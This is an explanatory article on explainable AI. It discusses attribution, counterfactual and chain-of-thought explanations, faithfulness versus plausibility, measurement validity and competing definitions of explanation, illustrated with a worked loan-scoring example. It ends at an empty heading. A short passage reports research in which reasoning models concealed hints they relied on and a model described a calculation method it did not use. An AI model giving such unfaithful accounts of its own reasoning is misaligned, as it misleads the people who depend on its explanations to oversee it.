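# Trust, explanation and rationale in explainable AI: what the words mean and why explainability methods are hard to compare

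## What explainability methods produce and how their claims are compared

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make models and their outputs understandable to people. Its researchers develop explainability methods, procedures that take a model or one of its outputs and produce information meant to help someone understand it. Papers typically report that a method explains a prediction, gives the model's rationale, or raises users' trust. Researchers use "explanation", "rationale" and "trust" in several senses and test each sense differently. Two papers can therefore report the same success after measuring different things, and readers may be unable to tell which method is better.

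Some early AI systems were easier to explain. MYCIN, a research prototype from the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, used rules written by people and could list the ones that had led to a diagnosis. Engineers who build a neural network don't write such rules. They set up a very large formula full of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the outputs fit the training data. Anyone with access to the model can read every number, but the numbers are not labelled with reasons, which is roughly what people mean when they call a model opaque or a black box. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that the strategies a model learns in training are inscrutable even to its developers because they are spread over billions of computations for every word.

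One option is to build a model that people can read from the start, such as a short list of rules. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer such models where they are feasible, but note that there is no known way to build a readable large language model. That leaves post-hoc explanation, which means explaining a model after it has been trained.

### The main kinds of output

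A feature attribution assigns each input feature a number for how much it contributed to one output. For an image, the features are pixels or regions, and the numbers usually appear as a heatmap. Many attribution methods measure contributions relative to a reference, or baseline, which is an input or set of inputs compared with the case at hand. Attribution is the most familiar kind of output. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 70.6% reported using it, and together they named 16 techniques.

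A counterfactual states what would have to change in the input for the output to change. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan but would have received it with an income of £45,000. The statement relates the decision to facts about the applicant without describing how the model works internally.

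For text models, an explainability method may highlight some of the input words and present them as the reason for the output. Researchers often call these words a rationale, though the term has other uses. A common way to produce one is to compute an attribution score for each word, keep the few words with the highest scores, and discard the scores.

Generated text explanations are reasons written in sentences. They can come from a separate component trained on human explanations, or from a language model that a user asks to explain its own answer.

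A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer. The model produces each new word from everything before it, so this text can affect the answer, whereas a reason written afterwards cannot. It is hard to tell by reading whether a given sentence did. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted a model many times from successive points in its reasoning on a competition geometry problem and recorded how often it reached the same final answer. Two steps read almost alike, each raising the possibility of an error in the setup. The first left the probability of that answer unchanged, while the second, which uncovered a sign error in the placement of one point, raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Chains of thought also leave out some of what influenced the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites experiments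 by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

The last kind is analysis of a model's internals, in which researchers try to trace its computation. Anthropic's researchers traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths, one approximating the sum and the other working out its last digit. As of March 2025, the method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of tens of words.

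### One refused loan, three explanations

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with this model, where income and debt are in thousands of dollars:

score = 33 + income − 2 × debt + years of credit history − 5 × missed payments

The bank lends to anyone who scores 60 or more. An applicant earns $40,000, owes $14,000, has three years of credit history and has never missed a payment. The score is 33 + 40 − 28 + 3 = 48, so the bank refuses the loan. This formula is a useful example because a reader can check every explanation of it by hand, although a formula this short needs no explainability method.

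The applicant asks why, and gets three things. The first is an attribution, with the average approved applicant as the reference.

| Input | Applicant | Average approved applicant | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $40,000 | $45,000 | −5 |
| Debt | $14,000 | $8,000 | −12 |
| Credit history | 3 years | 10 years | −7 |
| Missed payments | 0 | 0.4 | +2 |
| Score | 48 | 70 | −22 |

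The second is a counterfactual: the application would have succeeded with an income of $52,000. The third is a letter from a text generator that the bank trained on its loan officers' old letters: "Your income is too low for the amount you asked to borrow."

The attribution ranks debt first, while the counterfactual includes only income, which came third in the table. Neither is wrong, because they describe different gaps. The table divides up the 22 points between this applicant and a typical successful one, a gap that doesn't depend on the pass mark. The counterfactual covers the 12 points between this applicant and the pass mark, which an extra $12,000 of income would supply exactly. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) uses this same setting to distinguish why the bank refused from what the applicant can do differently next time. The applicant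 may not notice that the counterfactual's advice holds only if the bank is still using the same model when they reapply.

Paying off $6,000 of debt also brings the score to 60, so it is another counterfactual. As *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) points out, each such change is sufficient but not necessary, and the one worth telling an applicant about is whichever is easiest for that applicant to make. The bank's formula doesn't include how hard each change would be for the applicant.

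In this formula, every input adds or subtracts points independently. When inputs interact, attribution and useful advice can differ even more. US lenders must tell refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the refusal, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed using attribution to choose those reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, test the idea on an invented applicant. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but either one alone adds nothing. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The attribution method splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower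 the score by the full 4. If the entry for credit use were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

The letter reads well, and a loan officer might have written it, but the amount requested is not an input to the formula.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did to reach its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, or how closely it matches reasons that people gave. This form of the distinction owes much to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which complains that many authors blur the two or never say which one they aim for.

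The bank's letter is plausible but unfaithful, and real explanations can be too. When Anthropic's researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, but they had found that it used a different method. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. In 2017 an image classifier turned out to be recognising pictures of horses by a copyright tag that tended to appear on them. A faithful heatmap for that classifier would highlight the tag, and most people would think the heatmap was broken. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) observes that someone looking at a strange heatmap cannot tell whether the explanation or the model has failed.

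Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human opinion of an explanation should play no part in testing its faithfulness, because people who already knew what the model had done would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. In their example, a judge reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, finds the accompanying reason sensible, and mistakes it for the model's actual basis.

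### From a word to a comparison

To get from a word such as "trust" to a claim that one method is better than another, a researcher takes several steps and makes a choice at each. To compare two versions of the bank's letter, the researcher first defines trust, for instance as a person's attitude towards a system on which they may depend at some risk. The researcher then chooses a test, perhaps a question asking refused applicants to rate the system from 1 to 7. Finally, the researcher turns the answers into a score, say an average of 5.2 for the first letter and 4.6 for the second, and reports that the first produces more trust.

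Social scientists call the property that a study sets out to measure the construct, and the concrete test that turns it into a number the operationalisation. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting numbers are meaningful and useful as measurements of that property. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought these terms to computer scientists in *Measurement and Fairness*. In their view, computer scientists tend to treat the construct and its operationalisation as the same thing. Their example is a system that selected patients for extra medical support. Its designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest need of care and used the cost of care as the measure. Black patients had had less access to care and so had lower costs for the same needs, and only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black. Even perfectly accurate cost figures would have measured spending rather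 than need.

Validity in this sense is a matter of degree, and Jacobs and Wallach break it into questions that also apply to the bank's letters. Does the rating cover the whole construct, including the part about risk, or only whether applicants liked the letter? Does it agree with other, better-tested measures of trust? Does it go up when the letter is merely more polite? Do people who give high ratings later act differently? Repeatability is a separate requirement. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher whose effectiveness score went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next, a jump that a change in the teaching is unlikely to explain.

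Even if two scores are each sound, comparing them is fair only if the methods explain the same thing and the researcher assesses the same property, using the same test and the same audience. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) similarly calls for common measures, a shared vocabulary and the same context. Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and the information offered about it the explanans. In the loan case, the table and the counterfactual have different explananda, because the table explains a gap between two scores and the counterfactual explains a yes-or-no decision. The question of which is more accurate has no answer until someone specifies what they should be accurate about. The audience must also match, because a letter that satisfies an applicant may be of no use to an auditor checking the bank for discrimination.

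A table can still be compared with a counterfactual if both are tested on the same task. An experimenter could give the table to one group of refused applicants and the counterfactual to another, then count how many in each group succeed at the second attempt. Moshkovitz and colleagues want the field to do more of this kind of testing. The test would measure how useful each explanation is for reapplying, but it would provide little evidence of faithfulness.

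Jacovi and Goldberg describe a thought experiment in which a heatmap over text marks random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users soon rely on the model more when the heatmap looks sensible, and their results improve. The heatmap would do well in a study of user performance, although by design it has no connection with how the model reached its answer. If a paper reported those results as "explanation quality", its numbers would be accurate, but a reader could easily mistake them for evidence of faithfulness.

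Slips of this kind can occur at any of the steps, and readers can't detect them from the word alone. At the first step, authors have used "fidelity", "transparency", "accountability" and "trustworthy" for what is essentially faithfulness, so a result about trustworthy explanations may involve no human participants. At the next step, researchers who agree on a word's meaning can still choose different tests. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications on automatic metrics for explanations and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of three well-known tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They attribute the conflict to different assumptions behind the tests about what an explanation implies about the model, rather than to measurement error. If they are right, more careful measurement will not remove the disagreement,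 and researchers will have to argue for one interpretation over another.

Readers could catch most of these differences if papers defined their terms. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness, 11% ran a user study, and 11% formally defined what their explanations were supposed to achieve. These figures are approximate, because the model's answers matched the researchers' in 88% of a sample of 25. Even so, anyone comparing two faithfulness results from this literature will often have to infer from the experiments what each paper meant by "faithfulness".

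## What counts as an explanation

Even authors who define "explanation" define it differently. Most of the differences concern four questions: what the explanation is about, whether it is an activity or the result of one, whether it has to be true to the model, and who decides whether it has succeeded.

### What the explanation is about

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) was a call for research proposals from the US Department of Defense's research agency. The agency wanted users to get explanations of individual decisions and to understand a system's general strengths and weaknesses and how it would behave in future. These are different things to explain. For example, a warning that a bank's model is unreliable for self-employed applicants concerns the model as a whole, not its decision to refuse one loan.

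*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) focuses on explanations of particular events. Drawing on more than 250 social science publications, Miller defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question and argues that such questions are contrastive. People ask why something happened instead of what they expected, and philosophers call the expected alternative the foil. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. It labels a picture "spider" rather than "beetle" because the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. The answer need not mention eyes or wings. If the foil is "octopus", the same answer fails, because an octopus can also have eight legs. The right answer is that the program has no category for octopuses. Some philosophers doubt that every why-question has a foil, since a curious person may want to know all the causes of an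 event.

What is being explained need not be a decision. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, separate explanations of how a network processes an input from explanations of what information the network contains. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, add explanations of structure in the data, because researchers sometimes study a model to learn about the world. It is easy to mistake facts about the model for facts about the world. The bank's score counts debt twice as heavily as income, but this is evidence that debt predicts default twice as strongly among borrowers only if the bank built the formula well from good records.

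Practitioners use explanations to learn about both the data and the model. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, where respondents could choose several goals, 58.8% used explanations to understand patterns in data and 52.9% to debug models. The same heatmap can help someone debug a model and mislead someone trying to understand the data. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) describes a heatmap that highlights the hospital's name on a cancer image. The heatmap accurately shows what the faulty model relies on, so a developer learns what to fix, but a doctor learns nothing about cancer from it.

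### An activity or a result

In ordinary English, "explanation" can mean the act of explaining or the words someone uses to explain. Miller separates three things: the thinking by which someone works out the causes and selects a few of them, the statement that results, and the exchange in which the explainer passes the knowledge on. For Miller, showing someone a chain of causes is only causal attribution, and that person may or may not be able to make an explanation from the chain.

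Palacio and colleagues define an explanation as the process of describing facts in a way that helps a person understand something about them, and they call its output the explanans. Interpretation is a further step, in which someone assigns meaning to that output. For example, a heatmap can show how sensitive an image classifier's output is to each pixel. The numbers in the heatmap are the explanans. If someone sees bright pixels on a chicken's beak and concludes that the classifier recognised the bird by its beak, that conclusion is an interpretation, and it can be wrong even if every number is right. Palacio and colleagues would call the heatmap the output of an explanation, whereas Miller would treat it as material for an explanation.

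In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) distinguishes an analyst, who reads evidence about the model and writes an account, from a recipient, who reads that account with different background knowledge. Zhong defines explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account *intended* to make an outcome understandable. A letter that confuses the applicant could meet this definition, because the bank meant it to be clear. It would not meet Palacio and colleagues' definition, which requires the description to help the reader understand. So two researchers can reach opposite verdicts on the same letter if one scores its text and the other scores what readers learn from it.

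### Whether it has to be true to the model

Gilpin and colleagues (2018) judge explanations on two scales. An explanation is interpretable if people can understand it, and it is more complete if it lets them anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. It is hard to do well on both. A list of every parameter and operation in a neural network is perfectly complete, but nobody can understand it. In the loan example, "the bank dislikes debt" is easy to understand but lets people predict few of the bank's decisions, while the formula lets them predict all of them. They recommend comparing methods along the whole range from the simplest description to the most complete, because a researcher who tests only one-sentence explanations may prefer a method that does badly when users want more detail.

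An explanation can accurately describe a faulty model, as the heatmap with the hospital's name did. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) therefore lists predictive accuracy and descriptive accuracy as separate criteria.

Some definitions do not require an explanation to be true. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) define an explainable AI as one that, for a given audience, produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand. Read literally, this covers a system that gives clear but false reasons, such as the bank's letter-writing text generator. They probably did not intend that, since their glossary associates explainability with an accurate stand-in for the decision maker. But a reader who takes only the definition from the survey will miss this condition.

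Researchers sometimes define an explanation by one standard and test it by another. The inventors of layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method, defined an explanation mathematically as a set of contributions from the inputs that add up, at least approximately, to the model's output. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of the experiments in the original paper instead demonstrate the visual quality of the heatmaps. A heatmap can look sensible even when its contributions don't add up to the output, and the reverse is also possible.

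### Who decides whether it has succeeded

DARPA judged explanations by their effects on users. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) acknowledges that an automatic measure would be convenient but requires experiments with people. Evaluators were to compare a system with full explanations, the same system with partial explanations or none, and a standard system that could not explain itself. They would measure users' satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their performance at a task and whether they trusted the system appropriately. These experiments indirectly test whether an explanation is true, because a user who believes a false one will tend to mispredict what the system does next.

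Gilpin and colleagues (2022) also start from the audience. In their example, a self-driving car hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer needs to know how the car's software interpreted its inputs, a passenger needs to know there was a person in the road, and a court needs to know which rules produced the decision and who is responsible for the damage. But they do not think an audience's approval is enough. They cite a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer as evidence that people will accept an empty statement if it has the grammatical form of an explanation.

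Schuster and Boge propose a test that does not depend on an audience. Researchers seldom have a correct explanation to check others against, so the test uses agreement instead. Each method must first give consistent results across related cases, and different methods must then give the same explanation in comparable contexts. They accept that several methods can agree and all be wrong, so they check each method first. This reduces the risk, but methods with a shared flaw could still pass both checks.

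| Source | Explanandum | Activity or result | Must it be true to the model? | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunning and Aha | Single decisions, general strengths and weaknesses, future behaviour | Result, shown to a user | Not stated, but users' predictions test it indirectly | Users, in experiments |
| Miller | A particular event, against a foil | Two activities and a result | Yes, it gives causes | The person who asked |
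| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | The model's functioning | Result | Not in the definition itself | A given audience |
| Palacio and colleagues | Facts about the model, such as its parameters | Activity | Yes, it describes facts | The person who has to understand |
| Gilpin and colleagues (2018) | How a network processes an input, or what it contains | Result | Yes, by degrees | People for readability, predictive power for completeness |
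| Schuster and Boge | One prediction, the whole model or structure in the data | Result | Yes | Agreement among consistent methods |
| Zhong | An event or outcome | Both | Claims about causes need evidence | The recipient, in a separate test |

### Interpretability and explainability

Suppose the bank prints its formula in a leaflet and does nothing else. Researchers would disagree about whether its model is interpretable, explainable or both. Miller treats the two words as synonyms for the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision, so the model would be both to the extent that applicants can follow the formula. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define interpretability as a passive property of a model that makes sense to an observer, while explainability involves some action by the model to clarify its workings. Under their definitions, the bank's model would be interpretable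 but not yet explainable.

Gilpin and colleagues (2018) also want more than a readable formula. They say an explainable model must be able to defend its actions, give relevant answers to questions and be audited. In their view, every explainable model is interpretable, but some interpretable models are not explainable. Zhong finds other authors who hold the reverse, that a model can explain its outputs by default if people can see how it works.

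Moshkovitz and colleagues use "interpretable" for readable models and "explainability" for post-hoc methods, so the words are close to opposites. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) instead identifies transparency and post-hoc explanation as two competing notions of interpretability. Researchers who study the internals of opaque networks call their field mechanistic interpretability, although these networks are the standard examples of models that are not interpretable.

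Authors do not always keep to their own distinctions. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues complain that using "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably prevents common ground, and then define interpretability partly as the ability to explain. Because usage is inconsistent, two reviews of explainable AI can cover different research. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (Gerlings, Shollo and Constantiou, 2020) left "interpretable" out of its search terms and arrived at 64 papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues searched for both words because authors also use "interpretability" for post-hoc work.

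### Trust inside the definition

Gilpin and colleagues (2018) describe explainable models as ones that can summarise the reasons for a network's behaviour, "gain the trust of users", or produce insight into causes. Under this definition, the claim that explainable models gain trust is only partly circular. If gaining trust were the only criterion, no experiment could produce a counterexample, because a model that users distrusted would not count as explainable. But the definition joins the three abilities with "or", so a model could qualify by summarising the reasons for its behaviour and still leave users suspicious.

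DARPA's programme aimed to combine explainable models with "effective explanation techniques" so that users could understand, appropriately trust and manage AI systems. "Appropriately" matters because a technique that led people to trust a bad system would be a failure. "Effective" is more troublesome. If an explanation is effective only when it produces appropriate trust, then the claim that effective explanations produce such trust is again true by definition. The programme's experiments avoid this problem because the evaluators can tell who has received an explanation before they measure anyone's trust, which can then rise, fall or stay the same.

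Trust is a common reason for doing explainability research. Gerlings and colleagues identify it as a major motive in the papers they reviewed, and 58.8% of the practitioners in Moshkovitz and colleagues' study named it as a goal. Miller raises the possibility that, if the aim is to generate trust, a convincing explanation might sometimes be better than one that is more likely to be true. Gilpin and colleagues (2018) call it fundamentally unethical to use a simplified description to increase trust if users cannot understand its limitations. Four years later, Gilpin and a different group of co-authors criticised the emphasis on trust itself, arguing that developers can win users' trust without making the system trustworthy.

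### Four philosophical accounts of one refusal

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what makes an answer to "why?" an explanation. Their accounts lead to different verdicts on the bank's three answers: the table of contributions, the counterfactual about income, and the letter about the amount requested.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* credits Carl Hempel, who published the central paper with Paul Oppenheim in 1948, with structuring the whole later debate. Hempel treated an explanation as an argument, as Salmon notes in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*. The statement to be explained (the explanandum) must follow logically from the statements that explain it (the explanans). The explanans must be true and must contain a general law that the deduction needs.

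The bank can build such an argument from the scoring formula, the rule that it refuses everyone who scores below 60, and the applicant's four figures, which together entail the refusal. The table contains the score of 48, so it would also entail the refusal if the bank added the pass mark. The counterfactual does not entail it, because an income of $52,000 could have been enough without $40,000 being too little. The letter fails because it falsely implies that the bank compares income with the amount requested.

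The formula is probably not a law, because the bank could change it tomorrow. Erasmus and colleagues argue that a neural network's configuration can serve as the law, in which case anyone who can deduce an output from the network has explained that output. Schuster and Boge are sceptical, and add that the argument has little to do with what XAI researchers do.

Deduction also works in directions in which explanation does not. Given a flagpole's height and the angle of the sun, one can deduce the length of its shadow, but one can also deduce the height from the shadow, and the shadow does not explain the height. The loan formula has the same weakness. From the score of 48 and the applicant's other three figures, anyone can deduce a debt of $14,000:

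debt = (33 + 40 + 3 − 48) ÷ 2 = 14

Yet the score is not the reason why the applicant owes the money.

**Causes and interventions.** In Wesley Salmon's first alternative, which was statistical, an explanation sorts cases by every factor that changes the probability of the outcome and leaves out the rest. Suppose the bank refuses more applicants from one postcode, but only because people there owe more. Among applicants with the same four figures, the postcode doesn't change the probability of refusal, so the explanation leaves it out. The explanation includes the applicant's clean payment record, even though it made a refusal less likely.

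Salmon later required an explanation to trace the causal process that led to the outcome. A record of the bank's program multiplying the debt by two and adding up the terms would qualify, but an imitation of the program would not. Suppose an analyst finds that a simple rule, "refuse anyone whose debt is more than a third of their income", reproduces nearly all the bank's decisions. The rule gives the right result here, since the applicant's debt is 35% of their income, but the program never divides debt by income. Salmon's requirement matters for XAI because many post-hoc methods explain a complicated model by fitting a simpler one to its outputs. Philosophers who hold what Schuster and Boge call functionalist accounts accept a model that describes and predicts the outputs well, even if it doesn't reproduce their causes.

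On James Woodward's interventionist account, one thing causes another, roughly, if changing the first, with nothing else interfering, would change the second. An income of $52,000, a debt of $8,000 or a credit history of 15 years would on its own have raised the score to 60, so income, debt and credit history are all causes of the refusal. Missed payments affect the score, but this applicant has none, and no change to that figure alone could have led to approval. Changing the amount requested would have left the score at 48. On this account, therefore, the counterfactual counts as an explanation of the refusal, but the letter does not. The table counts as an explanation of the score, because each row gives the effect of replacing one of the applicant's figures with the average approved applicant's.

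A person cannot always make the same change that an intervention makes to the formula. If the applicant pays off $6,000 of debt by closing their oldest account, and this cuts their credit history from three years to one, the new score is 58 and the bank refuses again. The counterfactual about debt is true of the model, but it holds only if credit history stays the same.

**Unification.** Philip Kitcher holds that an explanation shows that an event fits a pattern of argument that also covers many other events. The scoring formula does very well by this standard because one short pattern yields every decision the bank makes. The counterfactual, given alone, does badly because it leaves out the pattern. The letter does badly too. Its reason, "Your income is too low", might suit many refusals, but the bank also refuses an applicant who earns $80,000, owes $30,000 and has no credit history or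 missed payments, for a score of 53.

Kitcher's account also shows why deducing a debt from a loan score does not explain the debt. People who have never applied for a loan have debts too, so a pattern that derives debts from loan scores covers few of them, while one that derives debts from what people borrowed and repaid covers them all. This account may be hard to apply to XAI because large networks may not have short patterns to find. Schuster and Boge note that the information bottleneck framework, one attempt at a general theory of how networks learn, turned out to apply to only some networks.

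In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) argues that an answer explains something only relative to a request with three parts: the fact in question, the alternatives to it, and a relation that determines what counts as relevant. He tells a story about a tower whose shadow spoils tea on a terrace. The owner explains the shadow by the tower's height. A guest later hears that the owner built the tower so that its shadow would fall on that terrace, and in that conversation the shadow explains the height.

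On this view, the table and the counterfactual are compatible because they explain the decision against different alternatives. The table compares the applicant's score with a typical approved score, while the counterfactual compares the refusal with an approval. If the applicant asks why the bank approved a neighbour with the same income, neither is enough, and the bank has to compare the two applications. The letter still fails because it presents something irrelevant to the decision as relevant.

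Kitcher and Salmon objected that this account threatens to let anything count as an explanation. The three-part scheme lets an applicant choose astrological influence as the relation of relevance, and the bank could then explain the refusal by the applicant's star sign. They argued that if van Fraassen rules out such relations, he has to accept that good theories have some objective virtue besides fitting what people observe, which he denied. For XAI, the objection means that a developer cannot defend an explanation merely by saying that it suits its audience. Someone also has to establish that the facts it cites made a difference to the output.

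The bank's letter does not count as an explanation under any of the four accounts, although users might like it best. The accounts differ on whether to favor the table or the counterfactual. Schuster and Boge conclude that different explanations of the same output can be legitimate for different purposes.

### What EU law requires

European law uses "explanation" in a narrower sense. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including credit-scoring systems. A person who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, separately entitles people to meaningful information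 about the logic of certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice interpreted that right in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated credit assessment had led a mobile phone company to refuse someone a €10-a-month contract. The court held that the person could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be. The bank's counterfactual has a good chance of meeting this standard, but its letter would fail because it does not describe the procedure the bank used. Neither law prescribes one technique, and Zhong likewise observes that their requirements depend on the context.

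### How often researchers define the word

Few authors specify what they mean by an explanation. Of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, about 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution, while 11% gave a formal definition. The researchers searched abstracts for "explainable", "interpretable" and the matching nouns. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash then picked out the papers that were mainly about explainability and answered the survey's questions about each one.

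The figure for definitions would be higher if it included careful definitions in words. Gemini was asked whether a paper claimed to contain a formal *mathematical* definition of interpretability or explainability, and Palacio and colleagues' definition would not qualify. The survey also counted only claims and did not measure how good the definitions or tests were.

The accuracy of the counts is also uncertain. The 88% agreement rests on only 25 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Even a 12% error rate matters for small shares. If Gemini wrongly answered "yes" 12% of the time, it would report user studies in about 12% of papers even if no paper had one. It probably didn't make errors at that rate on every question, because it found applications to speech in fewer than 1% of papers, but it could have done so on harder questions.

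The averages give each conference edition equal weight, however many papers it contributed. The paper describes the sample as covering 2023 and 2024, but its results include one conference's 2025 edition. Across editions, the share of papers with formal definitions ranged from 7% to 16%, and the share with user studies only from 9% to 11%. A further check, using Gemini, of 2025 conferences in computer vision and language processing found user studies in 19% to 20% of papers and mathematical definitions in at most 4%. The sample excludes conferences on human-computer interaction, where, according to the paper, user studies are more common. The results are therefore good evidence that machine-learning authors rarely give mathematical definitions or test explanations on people, but weak evidence about XAI research as a whole.

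The practitioner survey had 43 respondents, but its analysis excludes nine who used only interpretable models. Of the remaining 34, 70.6% worked in universities, so the results are weak evidence about industry. To check whether explanations were correct, 44.1% compared them with expert knowledge, which is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness. Another 14.7% did not check but assumed the explanations were correct because they matched what the respondents expected. Although 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, 76.5% said explainability methods had helped them significantly or moderately. People who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey.

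The 34 together named 40 different methods. Their reasons for choosing a method included ease of use or good documentation (52.9%), popularity (47.1%) and rigorous research behind it (29.4%).

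## Why feature-attribution methods disagree about the same prediction

Two attribution methods applied to the same prediction often rank the features differently. Neely and colleagues measured such disagreements in 2021 with a single rank correlation. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of how common they are and what people do about them. It began with interviews of 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who used attribution methods in their daily work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found that the methods disagreed.

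### What counts as a disagreement

The interviewees did not mind if two methods gave different numbers, and all but one thought the numbers were not directly comparable. Most cared about which features ranked highest (84%), whether a feature counted for or against the outcome (76%), the order of the top features (72%), and the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score (64%).

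Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) ÷ k

The refused loan applicant's score was 33 + 40 (income) − 2 × 14 (debt) + 3 (years of credit history) − 5 × 0 (missed payments) = 48. The table gives three attributions for this score to show how the measures work. The first compares the applicant with the average approved applicant, as before. The second compares the applicant with someone who has zero for every input. The third is the gradient, which is how much the score changes when an input goes up by one unit.

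| Input | Compared with average approved applicant | Compared with zero | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −5 | +40 | +1 |
| Debt | −12 | −28 | −2 |
| Credit history | −7 | +3 | +1 |
| Missed payments | +2 | 0 | −5 |

When features are ranked by absolute value, the top feature is different in each column. The gradient ranks missed payments first for an applicant who has never missed one, because it measures how a missed payment would change the prediction.

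For k = 2, the top features are debt and credit history in one of the first two columns, and income and debt in the other. They share one feature of two, so feature agreement is 1/2. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Debt is first in one and second in the other, so rank agreement is 0. Sign agreement counts shared features with the same sign, and debt's sign matches, so it is 1/2. Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign, so it is 0. The other two measures compare the order of a chosen set of features, here all four. Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, is 0.4. Pairwise rank agreement, the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order, is 4/6, or 0.67. The same disagreement can look moderate or total if a researcher reports only one of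 these measures.

### Six methods on four datasets

Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to models trained on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. Two of them, LIME and KernelSHAP, run the model on altered copies of the input. The other four use gradients. Plain Gradient uses them unchanged, Gradient × Input multiplies each one by the feature's value, and SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients averages them along a line from a reference input to the actual input, then multiplies each average by the difference in the feature's value between the two inputs.

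For a neural network that classified defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants, meaning that one method's ranking tended to reverse the other's. On the news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. LIME's rank correlations with other methods on those articles were about 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's were about 0.2 to 0.4. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which ranked whole regions of the image, had a correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which ranked single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Because the pairs ranked different things, these two figures are weak evidence of which pair is more alike.

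Some later authors summarize these results as a median correlation below 0.5. Krishna and colleagues give no such overall figure, and a single number would hide how much the results vary with the data and the measure. Some agreement is also expected by chance. The data described each defendant with seven features, and the researchers compared the top five. Two random lists of five out of seven share 71% of their features on average, so a feature agreement of 0.7 would not be evidence that two methods agree.

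Careless computation is unlikely to have caused the disagreement. Seven features have only 128 possible subsets, and the researchers used enough samples to compute KernelSHAP's values exactly. They ran the other sampling methods until more samples made little difference to the results.

A better clue is that, for the defendants, Gradient and SmoothGrad consistently produced similar results, as did Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Gradient and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in a feature, while Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients are meant to measure how much the feature's value contributed to the output. This is the difference between the third and second columns of the loan table.

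### How people chose between explanations

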